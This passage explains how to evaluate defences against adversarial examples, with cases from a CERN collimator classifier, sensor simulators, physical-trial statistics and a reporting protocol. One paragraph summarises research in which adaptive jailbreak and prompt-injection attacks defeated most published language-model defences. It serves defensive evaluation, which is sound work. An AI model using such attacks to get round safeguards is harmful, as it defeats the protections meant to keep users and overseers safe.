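For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random values and confirming that the attack then succeeds. For the LiDAR, the evaluator would tell the attacker the interval and see whether the forged pulses get through. If they still fail, the attack is faulty, and its failure against random intervals is little evidence that the defence works.

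A more common objection is that real attackers rarely have white-box access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. The assumptions behind all six held for some systems, but researchers often gave the attacker too much access. Companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. Black-box research also tended to assume more queries than was practical. The survey covered only access that companies grant, not what an attacker could learn by taking a product apart.

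*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that researchers usually require the change to the input to be imperceptible, but that a real attacker may not care whether anyone could notice it.

How much these differences matter depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues accept that a study of one spam filter, whose attackers can't access the model, needs a very different evaluation from a study of the worst case for a self-driving car. Ordinary or random inputs are unlikely to reveal the worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for one may find it much sooner and, as Goodfellow notes in his lecture, can then send the same input repeatedly.

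An attacker without gradients can still use random search, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes. The system's weakness is the same whether or not the attacker has gradients, though random search would normally take longer.

Cost is a better reason to be sceptical of white-box results. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit to network intrusion detection systems. A company could reasonably decide not to buy such a defence for that reason, but if it does buy one, it still needs to know whether the defence works.

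A white-box result doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice. For that, an evaluator needs results for attackers who know less. *Beware the Black-Box* examines whether defences that fail against adaptive white-box attackers might still stop these weaker ones. The weaker attackers must also adapt to the defence, or the test will be too easy.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe a black-box attacker who sees only a classifier's scores. A score-based attack makes small changes to an image and keeps those that reduce the lead of the correct label. AAA, an existing defence, leaves the label alone but alters the scores so that, over some ranges, the lead appears to grow when it is shrinking. The ordinary attack then keeps the wrong changes. Fu and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the weights, only the idea that the scores might be misleading. When progress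 stalls, this attacker reverses the rule and keeps changes that seem to make things worse, then switches back at the next stall. On ImageNet, this lowered the defended classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

### When does a failed attack count as evidence?

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers had attempted an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and found a stronger attack on every one, using only known techniques. One of these defences was the generative classifier that had earlier passed the check for gradient masking.

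The original tests overstated robustness because of ordinary mistakes in the attacks. ME-Net, a preprocessing defence, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its original evaluation used BPDA with several restarts but didn't average the gradient over different deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, ME-Net's accuracy was 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step (EOT) reduced it to 15%.

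A version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% accuracy under attack. The same kind of network with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was too weak to produce the worst cases.

Another defence had one detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes, although an attacker needs to fool only one of them. Targeting each wrong class in turn reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% when the detectors rejected 5% of clean images. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand attack, because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

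How an attack is implemented can matter as much as how it is designed. For a third defence, the designers' version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% of the time with another, although the two normally perform about equally well. This gap led Tramèr and colleagues to inspect the code. Their own attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without triggering the detector.

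Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for a particular defence. AutoAttack, the standard suite, had only partial success against two defences that they broke completely.

The same problem has since reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in the text a model reads. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often measured on fixed lists of known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence relied on a test prompt that the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and 95% when the attacker did. Even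 the lower figure would have shown that the defence was weak, but the original evaluations didn't include it.

The history strongly supports the third premise, but if every failed attack may simply have been too weak, no experiment could count in a defence's favour. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone could build a defence that stops it but is otherwise useless. Only a certificate can rule out every attack within its budget, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified budgets are typically too small to cover even all the changes that people can't see.

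An evaluator can explain why they stopped looking for a better attack. For the defence with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues gave several reasons. Neither the defence nor their attack was complicated, so there was little room for a hidden error. Doubling the number of PGD steps and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. An evaluator can also look for the warning signs of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken. These checks can't prove that a defence is robust, but a failed attack is much better evidence of robustness if it has passed them.

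### What an evaluator can do at each stage

The three stages of a sensing pipeline differ greatly in how easily an evaluator can use white-box knowledge.

| Stage of the defence | How the evaluator can attack it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Compute the exact gradient and attack thousands of stored inputs | The search stops too soon or pursues the wrong aim |
| Preprocessing | Run the real step forwards, and use its gradient or a smooth stand-in backwards | The stand-in points the attack in the wrong direction |
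| Sensor | Search for attacks in a simulator and try the best ones on real hardware | The simulator leaves something out, or there are too few physical trials |

If the defence is in the network itself, the evaluator can double the number of attack steps overnight and see whether the result changes. With a preprocessing defence, the evaluator must also check whether the gradient is useful, but every attempt still runs on a computer, so each result can be tested against the real software. Tramèr and colleagues advise including preprocessing in the attack whenever possible.

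Testing a sensor defence is much slower than testing a network, because the final attack attempts are physical trials. A sensor defence with no recorded failures may therefore have much less evidence behind it than a network with a robust accuracy of 40%.

### A particle accelerator's classifier

A study from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows what can happen when an evaluator tests a network without its preprocessing. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that helps operators of the Large Hadron Collider align bent crystals. These crystals steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, but only when they are at almost exactly the right angle. To find that angle, operators rotate a crystal while two monitors measure how many particles the beam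 loses. The network takes a window of these measurements and classifies the crystal as aligned or not.

Fink and colleagues used adversarial methods on an accelerator that nobody was attacking, to find the worst effect that plausible noise could have. Their perturbation budget allowed a disturbance that both monitors shared, as when the beam fluctuates, and a smaller one that could differ between them, as electronic noise does.

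Before a window reaches the network, preprocessing normalises it by subtracting the mean of each monitor's readings and dividing by their standard deviation. It then pads the start of the window with zeros until it is 630 values long. Standard attack software normally changes the network's input directly, after both steps.

A window of three readings shows why this is a problem. The readings 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the network receives −1, 0 and 1. An attack on the network's input might raise the last value to 1.1, but no readings could produce this input, because normalised values always have a mean of 0. If the attacker instead raises the last reading from 6 to 6.2, the mean and standard deviation also change, and the network receives about −0.98, −0.03 and 1.02. The last value rises by about 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the other two change as well. The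 effect is weaker in a long window, but it doesn't disappear.

Fink and colleagues ran the attack with and without a correct model of these steps. They passed every supposedly successful change through the full pipeline to check whether it was permitted and still changed the predicted label. The table gives results from one of their two software tools. Robustness here is the share of all 296 test windows whose predicted label the attack did not change, whether or not that label was correct.

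| What the attack modelled | Robustness reported by the tool | Robustness after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and padding | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Padding, but with the original mean and standard deviation | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Normalisation, but with changes allowed in the padding | 71.6% | 91.9% |

Across both tools, ignoring either step produced a gap of 9 to 23 percentage points between the reported and checked figures.

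The reported robustness figures are too low because the attack made changes that the pipeline prevents. When the attack could alter the padding, it appeared to change the labels of 84 windows, but only 24 of those changes remained after the check. A laboratory that relied on the tool's figure would have underestimated the classifier.

The checked figures are wrong in the opposite direction: they overstate robustness. The attack that modelled both steps changed the labels of 48 windows, twice as many as the 24 that remained after the check. The other attack concentrated on the padding and missed real failures, so discarding its impossible results removes the false alarms but doesn't recover those failures. An evaluator who made only this correction would report 91.9% robustness, although the better attack had already reduced it to 83.8%.

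The permitted disturbance mattered even more. One tool reported 79.4% robustness with the correct model, but only 9.5% when the attack ignored the preprocessing and could also change every value independently.

The study could model preprocessing exactly because normalisation and padding are simple formulas with usable gradients. If a camera has a proprietary ISP, the evaluator has to approximate the ISP, as Phan and colleagues did, and the approximation can introduce errors of both kinds.

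The whole system includes more than the full pipeline for one window. Operators look at how the network's answers change as the window moves along the scan, so a single wrong label may do no harm. Fink and colleagues therefore computed one disturbance for a whole stretch of a scan, and it suppressed the correct answer across 16 consecutive window positions. They demonstrated this on only one scan. An evaluator would face the same task with a car that remembers signs, as most cars in the traffic-sign field study did.

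### When a simulator flatters a sensor defence

A sensor simulator can also be wrong in either direction. If the simulated attacker can produce every raw reading that a real attacker can, and the rest of the simulation is accurate, the strongest simulated attack is at least as harmful as the strongest real one. The result may then be too pessimistic, but it won't hide a weakness. If the simulator leaves out readings that a real attacker can produce, the defence can look stronger than it is.

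A simulated attacker can easily be weaker than a real one. The simulator may allow too few forged points, as Sun and colleagues' limit of 200 now does, or leave out a whole kind of attack, as Domeke and colleagues' simulation did by corrupting only the long exposure.

A simulator with too little ordinary noise also makes a defence look stronger than it is, even if it models the attack perfectly. Suppose a camera uses its covered dark pixels to detect electromagnetic interference. In the simulator, their noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the designer sets the alarm at 3 units, which a clean row exceeds about 0.1% of the time. Interference that adds 5 units sets off the alarm in 97.7% of rows. On the real chip, the noise has a standard deviation of 2. With the alarm still at 3 units, 6.7% of clean rows would trigger it, so the designer raises it to 6 to restore the old false alarm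 rate. The alarm then detects the same interference in only 31% of rows.

Other errors make the defence look worse than it is. A simulated attacker may aim a laser perfectly at a moving car or know the exact position of every surface. If an attack succeeds under such conditions, the evaluator should try it on real hardware before rejecting the defence.

But if the attack fails on the hardware, that result is also hard to interpret. The search may have found a quirk of the simulator that the real sensor doesn't share, much as the attack at CERN exploited the padding. Before crediting the defence, the evaluator should adjust the attack using readings from the real sensor, and also run it with the defence switched off. If the attack fails without the defence too, the test can't show that the defence did anything.

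### How much 30 physical trials can show

Suppose an evaluator shows a printed pattern to a camera 30 times and it never causes an error. The success rate in the sample is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

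p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An adversarial pattern that works in about 9.5% of attempts would still fail 30 times in a row in 5% of 30-attempt experiments. If the attacker put that pattern on a sign that 1,000 cars pass, it would cause about 95 errors.

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The limit falls slowly, roughly as 3/n. Even one success raises it noticeably, to 14.9% for 1 success in 30 attempts. The first row applies to the traffic-sign field study, which tried each combination of attack and car three times, so its results for individual combinations are much less certain than the overall pattern.

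The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and physical trials often aren't. If the evaluator makes six attempts on each of five days and the pattern's success depends on the weather, the 30 attempts may contain little more information than five independent ones, for which the upper limit is 45%. Spreading the attempts over more days would help more than adding attempts on the same five days.

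An evaluator who splits 30 attempts evenly among five patterns tests each one only six times, but an attacker would use only the best pattern. If all six attempts with a pattern fail, the upper limit on its success rate is still 39%. It makes more sense to use a small first round to choose the most promising pattern and then test that one 30 times. The first round shouldn't count towards the final result, because luck in that round affected which pattern the evaluator chose.

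These limits apply only to the pattern and conditions that the evaluator tested. A thousand failed trials of a poor pattern would give a very precise estimate of that pattern's success rate, but they wouldn't show how well a better pattern would work.

### A reporting protocol

A useful report allows a reader to see which attacker the evaluator had in mind and how hard they tried. It needs six items:

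- **Entry point.** The report names the place where the attacker's change enters and lists any entry points that the evaluator didn't test.
- **Knowledge.** It states item by item whether the attacker knows the sensor and its settings, the preprocessing, the architecture, the weights, the training data, the defence and any random values.
- **Budget.** It gives the size and kind of change allowed, the number of queries or physical attempts, and the conditions, such as distance and light.
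- **End-to-end result.** It counts errors in the system's final decision and gives the number of trials as well as the percentage.
- **Adaptive attack.** It describes how the evaluator tailored the attack to the defence, which other attacks they tried, and what happened when they gave the attack more time.
- **Several levels of knowledge.** It gives the same result for attackers who know less, so that the reader can see how much protection depends on secrecy.

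In the screenshot study by Lin and colleagues, JPEG compression seemed a reasonable defence until the attacker knew about it, which shows why the last item matters.

A hypothetical camera at a railway level crossing can illustrate the protocol. The system warns approaching trains if a person is on the track, and it has a defence at each stage. The sensor uses dark pixels to detect electromagnetic interference and raises a separate alarm when it finds any. Preprocessing adds fresh random noise to each image, then removes it with a denoiser. The manufacturer has adversarially trained the network.

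The evaluator tests two entry points for an attack. The first is the scene, where a person crosses the track in a coat with a printed pattern. The second is the sensor's physical channel, where an antenna sends interference while a person in ordinary clothes crosses. The camera encrypts its connection, so the evaluator doesn't test edits to the digitised data and states this in the report.

The pattern may use any colours but can cover only the coat. The antenna must be at least 5 metres from the camera. All the crossings take place in daylight over 20 days, with the person 10 to 30 metres away. A trial counts as a failure if the system gives neither a warning nor an interference alarm at any point during the crossing, so a wrong label in one frame is not enough.

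To simulate the best-informed attacker, the evaluator computes the coat pattern using gradients taken through the denoiser and the network, averaged over many noise draws and viewing angles. The evaluator then adjusts the pattern using 500 photographs from the same model of camera. Doubling the number of steps makes no difference. The adapted interference switches off whenever the sensor reads its dark pixels. The table gives the results, with 95% upper limits.

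| Attack | What the attacker knows | Failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary coat) | – | 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
| Printed coat | The camera model only | 2 of 60 | 10% |
| Printed coat | Everything except the weights and the fresh noise | 9 of 60 | 25% |
| Printed coat | Everything except the fresh noise | 21 of 60 | 46% |
| Steady interference | The camera model only | 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
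| Adapted interference | Everything except the fresh noise | 3 of 60 | 12% |

The manufacturer could truthfully claim that the system withstands 97% of printed-coat attacks, but the claim would hold only for an attacker who knows nothing beyond the camera model. The next two rows of the table show that this protection depends heavily on keeping the design and weights secret.

The evaluator also has to find out which defences make the system more robust. With the denoiser switched off and a new pattern designed for the remaining system, the best-informed attacker succeeds in 23 of 60 crossings, which is too close to the 21 with it on to show that the denoiser helps. With an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the attacker succeeds in 55. The dark-pixel check can't contribute to any of the coat results, but it seems to help against interference, because the adapted signal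 causes 31 failures with the check off and 3 with it on. The true failure rate with the check on could still be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, so the manufacturer would need more trials before relying on it.
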